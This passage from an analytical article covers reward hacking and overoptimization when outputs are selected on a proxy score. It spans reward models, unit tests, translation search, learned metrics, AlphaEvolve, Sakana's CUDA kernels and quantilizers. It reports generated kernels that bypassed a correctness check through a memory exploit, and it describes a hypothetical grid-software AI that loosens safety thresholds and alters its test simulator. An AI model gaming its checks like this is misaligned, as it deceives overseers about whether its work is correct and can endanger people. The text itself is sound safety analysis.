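| Correct answers | Correct answers | rises | 18.1% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | falls, then rises | 1.4% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | rises, then falls | 70.8% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | falls | 9.7% |

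If the theory held exactly, best-of-n would eventually fail on about 80% of cases. But these shares were calculated from means and variances, not from observed declines, and accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 draws. The next table gives the results for four of the reward models. Its last three columns cover only the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, where accuracy rises and then falls.

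| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192, with stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

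Hacking cases probably make up less than the 71% shown in the first table. If that share held for the largest Skywork model, overall accuracy would be at most 33% even if every other case were always right, but the actual figure was 39.5%.

One reason for the mismatch is that many crossovers require more draws than the experiments make. Applied to the average scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, the crossover formula gives about 20 draws for one reward model on GSM8K and about a million for another on MATH. The predicted decline in the second case may be real, but it would not show up in an experiment that draws 8,192 candidates.

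Another reason is that the variance describes the whole distribution, while best-of-n depends only on the upper tail. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Some of their extra variance therefore comes from very bad answers whose scores are too low for them ever to be selected. On MATH answers from the model Pythia-12B, the scores of incorrect answers passed a standard test for normality on only 4.7% of problems with one reward model and on 45% with another.

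The declines are also less certain than they appear from the percentages. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the selected answer is usually one of the pool's three highest-scoring answers. Each problem's accuracy is therefore close to 0 or 1, and a single mis-scored answer can turn a success into a failure.

Yano and colleagues compared the predicted crossover with the best number of draws only on simulated, normally distributed scores. They report good agreement but give no measure of it, and when calculated exactly for such scores, the two can differ by a factor of 100. The formula is therefore better evidence of the curve's direction than of when to stop drawing.

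#### Stopping without labels

They nevertheless built a stopping rule on it that needs no answer key:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
3. If the lower one has the larger standard deviation, calculate the crossover.
4. Stop if the number of draws has reached the crossover, and otherwise draw again, up to a fixed budget.

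With a budget of 8,192 draws, the rule reduced the number of draws by 21% to 32% for the four reward models in the table. Accuracy over all cases hardly changed for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 percentage points for the fourth. At smaller budgets the rule sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to about 0.4 points with the largest Skywork model. It did better than five versions of an earlier stopping rule at large budgets.

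In the hacking cases, the rule recovered 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after 32 draws. Most of the damage from overoptimization therefore remains, and the rule's main benefit is that it needs fewer samples. The second step can also go wrong, because incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. This rarely does harm, since the rule stops early only if the distribution with the lower mean is also the wider one. Both conditions held in 1.4% of cases.

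Brown and colleagues found a plateau at around 100 draws, while the largest Skywork model improved from 35.4% at 128 draws to 39.5% at 8,192 on answers from the same collection. The two results cover different mixtures of problems, so comparing them does not directly measure progress. The comparison is still encouraging for reward models, because it suggests that the scorer caused part of the earlier plateau and that, with a better scorer, the average need not decline within 8,192 draws. However, the answers all came from language models of 2024 or earlier, and a reward model may make different errors on answers from current models.

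### Tests that only pass or fail

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and pass or fail it. An operator can generate programs until one passes and return it. The tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can also pass.

Suppose that every right answer passes and that a wrong one passes with probability f. A draw is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The operator returns the first answer that passes, so the probability that a returned answer is right is

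$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. The probability of having returned a right answer within n attempts is therefore this fraction multiplied by $1-(1-s)^n$, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes. With f = 0.05, that gives:

| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
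|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 20% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| p = 0.02 | 2% | 15% | 29% | 29% |

With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts at p = 0.02 would succeed 87% of the time. But there are 49 wrong answers for every right one, so a test that catches 95% of wrong answers still lets through more wrong answers than right ones. Reducing the false-positive rate f from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the ceiling on accuracy from 29% to 80%. A proof checker for formal mathematics has f = 0 in principle, which raises the ceiling to 100%.

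Tests can also reject right answers. When f is zero, the operator can keep drawing until a right answer passes, but otherwise these rejections lower the ceiling. If only half of the right answers pass, the ceiling at p = 0.02 falls from 29% to 17%. Brown and colleagues found both kinds of fault in widely used tests. In the programming-contest set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, 11.3% of problems had inconsistent tests, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on another.

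#### Measuring the ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests for each set as the verifier, and much more thorough tests that other researchers had already written as the true value. If the thorough tests also miss some errors, the real ceilings are lower than the measured ones.

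Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited resampling, several models could not match the accuracy GPT-4o reached on a single attempt. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Faulty programs that passed the tests also broke the requested naming and commenting conventions more often than correct programs did.

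Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but the formula predicts lower ceilings for weaker models even without this effect. With f fixed at 0.05, the ceiling drops from 83% to 29% when p drops from 0.2 to 0.02. The lower ceilings therefore do not show that weaker models' wrong answers are any better at passing tests.

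#### Why a plateau instead of a decline

A pass/fail test gives every passing answer the same score, so once one answer has passed, drawing more cannot raise the best score. The mix of right and wrong answers among those that pass also stays the same. With a graded score, more draws can keep raising the best score. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample is like raising the pass mark on a pass/fail test, and as the mark rises, the share of right answers that pass may fall faster than the share of wrong ones.

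In the earlier example, incorrect answers have the more variable scores and the crossover comes at about seven draws. About 66% of answers that score above 1 are right, compared with 26% of those above 4 and 7% of those above 5. An operator who returned the first answer to score above 1 would be right about 66% of the time, however long the search took, while one who kept looking for higher scores would be right less and less often.

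#### When wrong answers have a cost

The plateau assumes that returning a wrong program is no worse than returning nothing. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than an unsolved task. Let a right answer be worth 1, a returned wrong answer −c, and no answer 0. One more attempt then changes the expected value by

$$(1-s)^n\,\big[\,p-c(1-p)f\,\big],$$

where the first factor is the chance that the previous n attempts all failed. The bracket is the same for every n. For a single task with a known p, the operator should therefore either keep trying indefinitely or not start.

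The best number of attempts is finite when the tasks differ in difficulty and the operator cannot tell which are hard. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, with f = 0.05 and c = 1. The bracket is +0.16 for the easier tasks and −0.029 for the harder ones, so early attempts are worthwhile on average. But the easier tasks soon produce a pass and drop out. After nine attempts, about 8% of the easier tasks and 53% of the harder ones have still not passed, and another attempt does more harm than good. Nine attempts yield an average of 0.21 per task, while unlimited attempts yield 0.12. With c = 4, even the first attempt loses value on average, so the best number is zero.

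Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for each limit on attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because most tasks were either very easy or very hard. This share rose steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but gradually for the Code Llama models, whose best limits were much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

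These limits depend on the tasks, tests and models used, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A current model that solved the same simple tasks 90% of the time would have a ceiling of 99% at f = 0.05, so false positives would hardly matter. They would matter again on tasks hard enough to lower p to a few per cent, and those are also the tasks where operators have most reason to draw many candidates.

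## What has been observed in translation, reranking and program search

The same failures occur in systems built for practical use. The best-measured case is machine translation, where the proxy score is the probability that the translation model assigns to a sentence.

### The most probable translation is often empty

A neural translation model generates a sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word and to a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and the stop symbol, and systems traditionally looked for the most probable translation. They cannot check every candidate, since a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. So they use *beam search*, which keeps only a fixed number (the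 *beam size*) of the most probable partial translations at each step.

A wider beam tends to find more probable translations. In older statistical systems, these were usually better translations too. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems for eight language pairs and found that quality nearly always fell once the beam passed a certain size. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because the translations got shorter.

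Researchers came to call this the beam search curse, after *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018). It is severe when the beam is very wide. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, and its score fell by more than 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The system returned nothing for 37.3% of the sentences.

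Even a beam of 1,000 can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that cannot. It starts from the probability of the translation that beam search found. Each extra word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can safely drop any partial translation that has already fallen below the best complete one so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German:

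| Search | BLEU | Length compared with human translation | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

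For example, suppose the model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 60%. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The empty translation takes only one step, so it is more probable if the model gives a probability of 1 in 20,000 to stopping at once. At the same 60% per word, a 40-word translation has a probability of about 1 in 750 million, so the empty translation could outrank it with a much lower probability.

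In this example, the model's probabilities need not be badly wrong. Sampling translations at random from the model would give an empty one only once in 20,000 sentences. The error comes from using the probability of a single text as a measure of its quality. Always returning the empty translation gives a KL divergence of log 20,000, or 9.9 nats, from the base distribution, about the same as best-of-n with 54,000 draws.

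#### How a narrow beam hid the flaw

A beam of 10 keeps the ten most probable first words. If the stop symbol is not among them, the search discards the empty translation at the first step. A beam of 1,000 is much more likely to keep the empty translation. The other candidates lose probability with every added word, and eventually the empty translation is the most probable.

So the narrow beam gave good translations because it failed to maximize the score. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such models need "just the right amount of beam search errors". In chess, by contrast, deeper search has nearly always helped.

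A developer who tested models only with narrow beams would not have noticed the problem, and BLEU scores were a poor indicator of it. An older recurrent network scored 28.6 BLEU with a beam of 10, below the main model's 30.3, but its most probable translation was empty less often (47.7% of sentences). Even for the best of the four models tested, a larger one that scored 31.7, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

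Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the top-scoring translations were only 30% to 50% as long as the source. A common remedy divides the logarithm of the probability by the translation's length. On the roughly half of the test set where they could run exact search with this change, it scored 36.4 and a beam of 10 scored 36.3. Extra search no longer lowered the score, but it barely raised it, and a beam of 10 without the correction scored higher, at 37.0. Murray and Chiang instead added a fixed reward for each word and tuned its size. This recovered 22 points at a beam of 1,000, but the result was still up to a point below their best corrected system.

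*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still says that the empty translation is commonly the most probable one. These results come from models trained specifically to translate, and it is unclear how far they apply to current general-purpose language models. Better models may have less of the problem, judging by the 25.8% figure. But most users of current models would never see it, because these models usually pick each word at random according to its probability instead of searching for the most probable text.

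### Choosing translations with a learned metric

Developers can also draw translations at random and use a separate metric to choose among them. One such metric, COMET, is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used COMET to choose among 100 random translations for each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German to English and half from English to German.

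COMET compares each candidate with a reference translation, which is not available when a system is in use. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore used the candidates as references for one another and picked the one with the highest average score. This method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, is a form of reranking in which a candidate's proxy score depends on the other candidates.

Some of the selected translations contain wrong numbers and names. One German sentence says that a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gives the year as 1980. Another selected translation changes President Tebboune's name to Tebboene. In such cases, most of the 100 candidates had the right number or name, so a majority vote on that detail would have been correct.

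They then used a program to search all the selected translations for mismatched numbers and checked the results by hand. In translations selected with BLEU and chrF++, two older metrics that compare words and characters, 4.4% and 4.6% of numbers were wrong, respectively. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on a different kind of human rating. In nearly every comparison, names of people also matched the human translations less often with COMET than with the older metrics.

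To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail at a time in correct human translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. A wrong number therefore lowers a candidate's score about a sixth as much as a wrong noun, and slightly better wording elsewhere can make up for it.

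The main comparison is with other metrics and with beam search, not with candidates picked at random, so it does not show that COMET favours wrong numbers. COMET may just remove fewer of the errors that random translations contain. The results also do not show that the translations were worse overall, as they were in the experiments where the gold score fell. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred translations chosen by another learned metric to those from beam search. But an average gain in quality can hide a rise in one kind of error, which matters a great deal in a contract or a prescription.

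Amrhein and Sennrich retrained the metric after adding about 61,000 examples with deliberately damaged numbers and names, which they gave lower ratings. Selecting with the retrained metric produced fewer such errors, but it still did worse than BLEU or chrF++ in six of eight comparisons. The metric's correlation with human ratings of whole translation systems hardly changed, staying on average within 0.006 of the original's, so comparing the two versions by that correlation would have missed the difference in how they treat numbers.

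The problem gets worse when developers use the same metric to choose translations and to evaluate them. Because of the optimizer's curse, the chosen translation's score is too high on average, and evaluation misses the same wrong numbers in the translation that selection missed. Evaluating with a different metric removes part of this bias, but two metrics trained on similar human ratings probably share some errors.

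### Programs that exploit their tests

Program search usually has a more objective score, because a computer can run each candidate and measure the result. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works in a loop:

1. A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and writes changed versions of them.
2. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and gives it a score.
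3. The higher-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The programs it generated were usually search methods themselves, each with a fixed time (100 seconds, for example) to find the best mathematical object it could. One call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates.

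Repeated selection also selects much more strongly than best-of-n with the same number of programs. Keeping the best of four makes a program at most four times as likely. Ten rounds of this, each starting from the previous winner, can make a particular chain of changes about a million times as likely. The KL divergence can reach 6.4 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 1,600 programs at once. Choosing the best of 40 at once, which also uses 40 programs in total, gives only 2.7 nats.

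Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the problem setup instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from evaluators that checked a continuous condition only at separate points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models as judges.

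In mathematics, this problem can be avoided because the winning object can be studied separately from the program that found it. For a problem about finite fields, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Without such a proof, confidence in the result depends heavily on the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

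Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns of a simpler loophole. Users often subtract a penalty from a program's score when it breaks a rule. If breaking the rule raises the score by 10 and the penalty is 8, the program still gains 2 points by breaking it. The guide recommends a much larger penalty.

#### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a working kernel, then evolves faster versions, four at a time. If a kernel's output is correct, its score is its speed relative to the PyTorch version.

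The median speedup over 250 test operations was 1.34 times, but the company's project page claimed speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. Then a Twitter user testing the published kernels found that some bypassed the correctness check. Lange and colleagues say the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check, and that they have since made the code more robust.

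They do not say whether the language models wrote the exploit on purpose or came across it by chance. Selection works the same way in either case. A kernel that bypasses the check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it can be much faster than any kernel that does, and the search keeps it and builds on it.

Fixing the evaluation code did not fix the faults in the tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the operations and examined the results closely. Two of their examples show how a kernel can produce correct output and still earn a misleading score.

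In one task, the program multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row by one number, but the PyTorch version did not use this shortcut. A kernel that did was 51 times as fast. The speedup is real, but any competent programmer could have achieved most of it by rewriting the PyTorch code. The earlier paper's summary listed this operation among its best results.

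The other task includes a function called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. By an oversight in the task, the list has only one entry, so softmax always gives 1 and nobody needs the resulting operation. The winning kernel had the 1 hard-coded and scored a speedup of 124 times. Testing it on more inputs would not have exposed the problem, because its output is correct for all of them.

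A few such results can dominate an average. Over 200 tasks, a single score of 124 adds about 0.6 to the average. After Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 tasks with faults of this kind, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Most of the exclusions were based on a language model's judgement that the PyTorch version was inefficient, so the filter is imperfect and may have removed some useful speedups.

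Some of the remaining speedups depended partly on input size. The researchers had tuned each kernel on inputs of one size. On other sizes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

#### How common such failures are

Neither account of the memory exploit gives a count. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana said the exploit worked "in a number of cases". In its paper, the company wrote "a small percentage of cases".

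An outside test suggests that more of the results were affected. *EvoEngineer* (2025) remeasured the published kernels and found that, for what appear to be the benchmark's basic operations, the median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82 times, so the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. The number of operations on which a kernel at least matched PyTorch fell from 63 to 22. However, the original figures came from scripts that Sakana had not released, so differences in measurement may explain part of the drop. When the researchers reran the search with the flaw fixed, they got a median speedup of 1.10 times. The method does produce real improvements, but they are much smaller than the headlines suggested.

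These cases show that strong selection finds loopholes in real systems, but not how often, because they are the cases that somebody noticed and reported. People are likely to check a claimed speedup of 147 times, but they probably wouldn't check a false gain of 10%. Outsiders could test Sakana's kernels because the company had published them. A company that kept its winning kernels private might never have learned of the exploit. The translation studies covered every sentence in a test set, so they do give rates, but only for a few models and language pairs.

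Measuring a rate for program search requires checking every winner, even those that look ordinary, against a test that the search could not use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this design for thousands of runs on kernels and other algorithms, with a separate set of realistic tasks for evaluating the code.

Developers have begun to add similar checks. Before comparing its own kernels with Sakana's, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used a language model to screen the fastest published kernel for each of 59 problems for signs of gaming. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to test winners on held-out data after the search. This works best if they do it once. A user who keeps rerunning the search until a winner passes is also selecting on the held-out test, so any flaws in that test can affect which program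 wins.

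## Mild selection in theory: quantilizers and their limits

An operator who cannot remove every flaw from a score can still select less strongly on it. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of taking the top scorer. Her method limits how much harm selection can add, even when the operator doesn't know what is wrong with the score.

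### How a quantilizer works

A *quantilizer* has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It returns only candidates whose proxy scores are in the top fraction q of the base distribution and keeps their relative probabilities, so a candidate that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. With q = 1, it reproduces the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes close to always returning the highest-scoring candidate the base distribution can produce.

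MIRI's summary of the paper suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. Suppose an AI system is scored only on how much it reduces cancer rates. A plan that gives people some other fatal illness before they develop cancer might score very well. Few people would carry out such a plan, so a quantilizer would seldom choose it, whereas a system that took the highest score would choose it every time.

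Sampling gives a close approximation:

1. Draw N candidates from the base distribution.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Keep the m candidates with the highest scores, where m = qN.
4. Return one of these m at random.

With q = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the procedure picks at random from the top ten candidates. It approaches an exact quantilizer as N grows with q fixed. With m = 1, it is best-of-n. If several candidates tie at the cutoff, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as in the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

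### The guarantee

A quantilizer spreads all its probability over a share q of the base distribution. Each candidate above the cutoff therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and each one below it becomes impossible. Write Q for the base distribution and P for the distribution after selection. Then for every candidate y,

$$P(y) \le \frac{Q(y)}{q}.$$

Now let c(y) be a hidden cost that the score ignores. It can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all candidates gives

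$$E_P[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_Q[c].$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 thus raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundredfold. If the cost is 1 for disastrous candidates and 0 for all others, the same bound applies to the probability of a disaster.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. Suppose a method guarantees that every non-negative cost rises at most 1/q-fold. This includes a cost that is 1 for a single candidate and 0 for the rest, so the method cannot make any candidate more than 1/q times as likely. To maximize the average score under this cap, the method must raise the top-scoring candidate's probability to the cap, then the next candidate's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the top fraction q, so the result is a quantilizer. However, the theorem applies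 only to the proxy score, so a quantilizer may not achieve the highest true value.

### Best-of-n has a similar bound

In the sampling procedure, a draw can be returned only if fewer than m of the other draws outrank it, and then its chance is 1/m. A candidate at quantile u therefore becomes

$$\frac{N}{m}\,\Pr(\text{fewer than } m \text{ of the other } N-1 \text{ draws score higher})$$

times as likely as in the base distribution. This factor is at most N/m, or 1/q. For best-of-n, m is 1, which gives the familiar limit of n. Best-of-100 therefore raises any hidden cost at most a hundredfold, just like a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

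By Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer must then have at least as high an average score. Its average quantile is 1 − q/2, compared with n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. The table compares the two methods at n = 16 and adds a weaker quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-16. The third column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Procedure | Average quantile | Average score in standard deviations | Largest increase in probability | KL divergence in nats |
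|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.941 | 1.77 | 16-fold | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 0.969 | 1.97 | 16-fold | 2.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.16 | 0.920 | 1.52 | 6.3-fold | 1.8 |

The first quantilizer scores higher because it always returns a candidate from the top sixteenth, whereas the best of 16 draws falls below that level 36% of the time. But at equal KL divergence, best-of-16 scores higher. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the operator wants to limit the KL divergence or the largest increase in probability. Limiting the largest increase in probability also limits the risk from rare disasters, which a KL limit alone does not do, as the earlier results on heavy-tailed errors showed.

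The quantilizer's advantage also requires more computation. Picking at random from the top ten of 160 draws gives an average quantile of 0.966, which is 0.025 higher than best-of-16 but takes ten times as many draws. For most operators, best-of-n with a modest n is a reasonable substitute.

### How the risk grows with selection

If one base output in a million is disastrous, the probability of returning a disastrous output is at most 1 in 10,000 with 100 draws and at most 1 in 100 with 10,000 draws. The extra draws raise the limit on the risk a hundredfold, but if scores are normally distributed, they raise the average score of the selected output only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

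If disasters are bad enough, selection beyond some point therefore does more harm than good. Suppose the score is accurate except that it ranks disasters above everything else, and that a disaster is as bad as losing 1,000 standard deviations of true value. The best n is then about 300, with an average true value of 2.6. At n = 10,000 the average is about −6, because one selected answer in a hundred is a disaster.

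That example assumes the worst case. Best-of-n comes close to its bound when disastrous candidates outrank all others, because it then returns a disaster whenever it draws one. This happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where ε is the base probability of a disaster. When nε is small, this probability is only slightly below nε. A quantilizer reaches its bound whenever all the disasters lie above the cutoff, regardless of how they rank among the other candidates above it. The kernels that bypassed Sakana's correctness check are a realistic example of bad candidates at the very top.

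The risk does not always grow with n. If the score has no connection with whether a candidate is disastrous, the probability of disaster stays at one in a million for every n. If all the disasters sit near the 99.5th percentile, best-of-100 makes them about 61 times as likely, but best-of-1,000 makes them only about 7 times as likely, because the larger sample usually contains a candidate that scores higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 excludes them. Operators rarely know where the disasters rank, so they need a bound that does not depend on that rank.

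The number of outputs also matters. A service that answers a million questions a day would produce about one disaster a day without selection, and up to 100 a day with best-of-100.

### A model in which full optimization is catastrophic

The bound is not useful when q is close to zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study that extreme in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The candidates in their model are policies, or rules for how an AI system acts. A designer first fixes a proxy score for outcomes. The system then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected score. The score is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the system reaches it.

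One of their examples is a coding system that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This creates a serious risk of a blackout. A system that made random changes would be unlikely to do much damage, because even writing a change that the grid's engineers would accept takes skill.

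Marklund and colleagues call an average true value catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline comes from the best policy that someone could choose with no information about the environment or the true value. They picture a robot with an untrained controller, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower baseline is much worse, and comes from a highly capable system that maximizes an arbitrary score and rearranges the world to no good purpose. Because the threshold may be as high as the harmless baseline, an outcome can count as catastrophic without being what most people would call a catastrophe.

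#### How much the score must contain

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true value that a proxy score must contain for the system to stay above the threshold. It assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes the system can bring about.

In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability p and attainable with probability α. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The score therefore has to rank a safe outcome first among the attainable ones in about 1/α different situations. For the system's choice to be safe with probability v, the score must contain at least

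$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about the true value. If p is one in a thousand, α is one in a million and v is one half, the requirement is about 4 million bits. A human judgement between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

The factor 1/α accounts for almost all of this. Making each outcome a thousand times harder to attain raises the requirement a thousandfold, while making safe outcomes a billion times rarer raises it only from 4 million to 19 million bits.

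#### Testing the assumptions

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is impractical, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the formula measures how rare safe outcomes are, not how long their descriptions are. For it to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. Safe outcomes may be that rare among arbitrary strings of data, most of which are noise, but a system could never bring about most of those strings. Rarity on that scale is therefore hard to reconcile with the assumption that safety and attainability are unrelated.

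Several million bits may also be obtainable. Reward models usually start from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains information about what people value beyond what any comparisons provide.

The assumption of independent values is the least realistic, since it means that the system learns nothing about similar outcomes from judging one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true value. The factor 1/α then depends on how often the system can attain at least one outcome in the group. They argue that the factor stays just as large, using the extreme assumption that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

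This seems wrong for broad groups. If a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the system can attain at least one of them 63% of the time, so the factor falls from a million to about 1.6. "The grid keeps running and nobody tampers with the tests" describes a very large group of outcomes, and a capable system could bring about one of them in most environments. The theorem shows that catastrophe follows when values do not generalize across such groups, but how well actual reward models generalize is an empirical question.

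#### The right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues also analyse a system with limited selection pressure. It chooses policies at random, with probabilities

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{Q(y)\,e^{\lambda S(y)}}{Z},$$

where Q is uniform over the best uninformed policies, S is the expected proxy score, λ is the selection pressure, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is the ideal solution to the KL-penalized training problem of RLHF, with β = 1/λ.

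They call their result Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer may supply, some proxy score within that limit, combined with some selection pressure λ above zero, yields a higher average true value than the harmless baseline. This holds as long as the base policies sometimes differ in true value. The outcome is then also above the catastrophe threshold.

Expanding the formula for small λ shows why:

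$$E_{P_\lambda}[V] \approx E_Q[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_Q(S,V).$$

Selecting on any score that is positively correlated with true value among the base policies raises the average true value if the selection pressure is low enough. At high pressure, the correlation no longer predicts the effect, because the average depends mostly on the highest-scoring policies, and it can fall. In experiments with gold reward models, the gold score also rose at first and often fell as pressure increased.

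The theorem is weaker than "safe and useful" might suggest. It shows that a suitable score and pressure exist, but not how to find the pressure for a score that a developer already has. It also doesn't show how large the improvement is, and it could be tiny. Because the theorem concerns only the average, rare disasters can still become more likely. If the scores span a range R, this method can make a policy up to $e^{\lambda R}$ times as likely, or about 100 times for R = 1 and λ = 4.6. A quantilizer's bound holds even if scores have no upper limit.

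### What the base distribution has to supply

Every guarantee of this kind limits risk only to a multiple of the base distribution's risk. If one base output in 50 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce only disasters. The bound is informative only for failures rarer than q.

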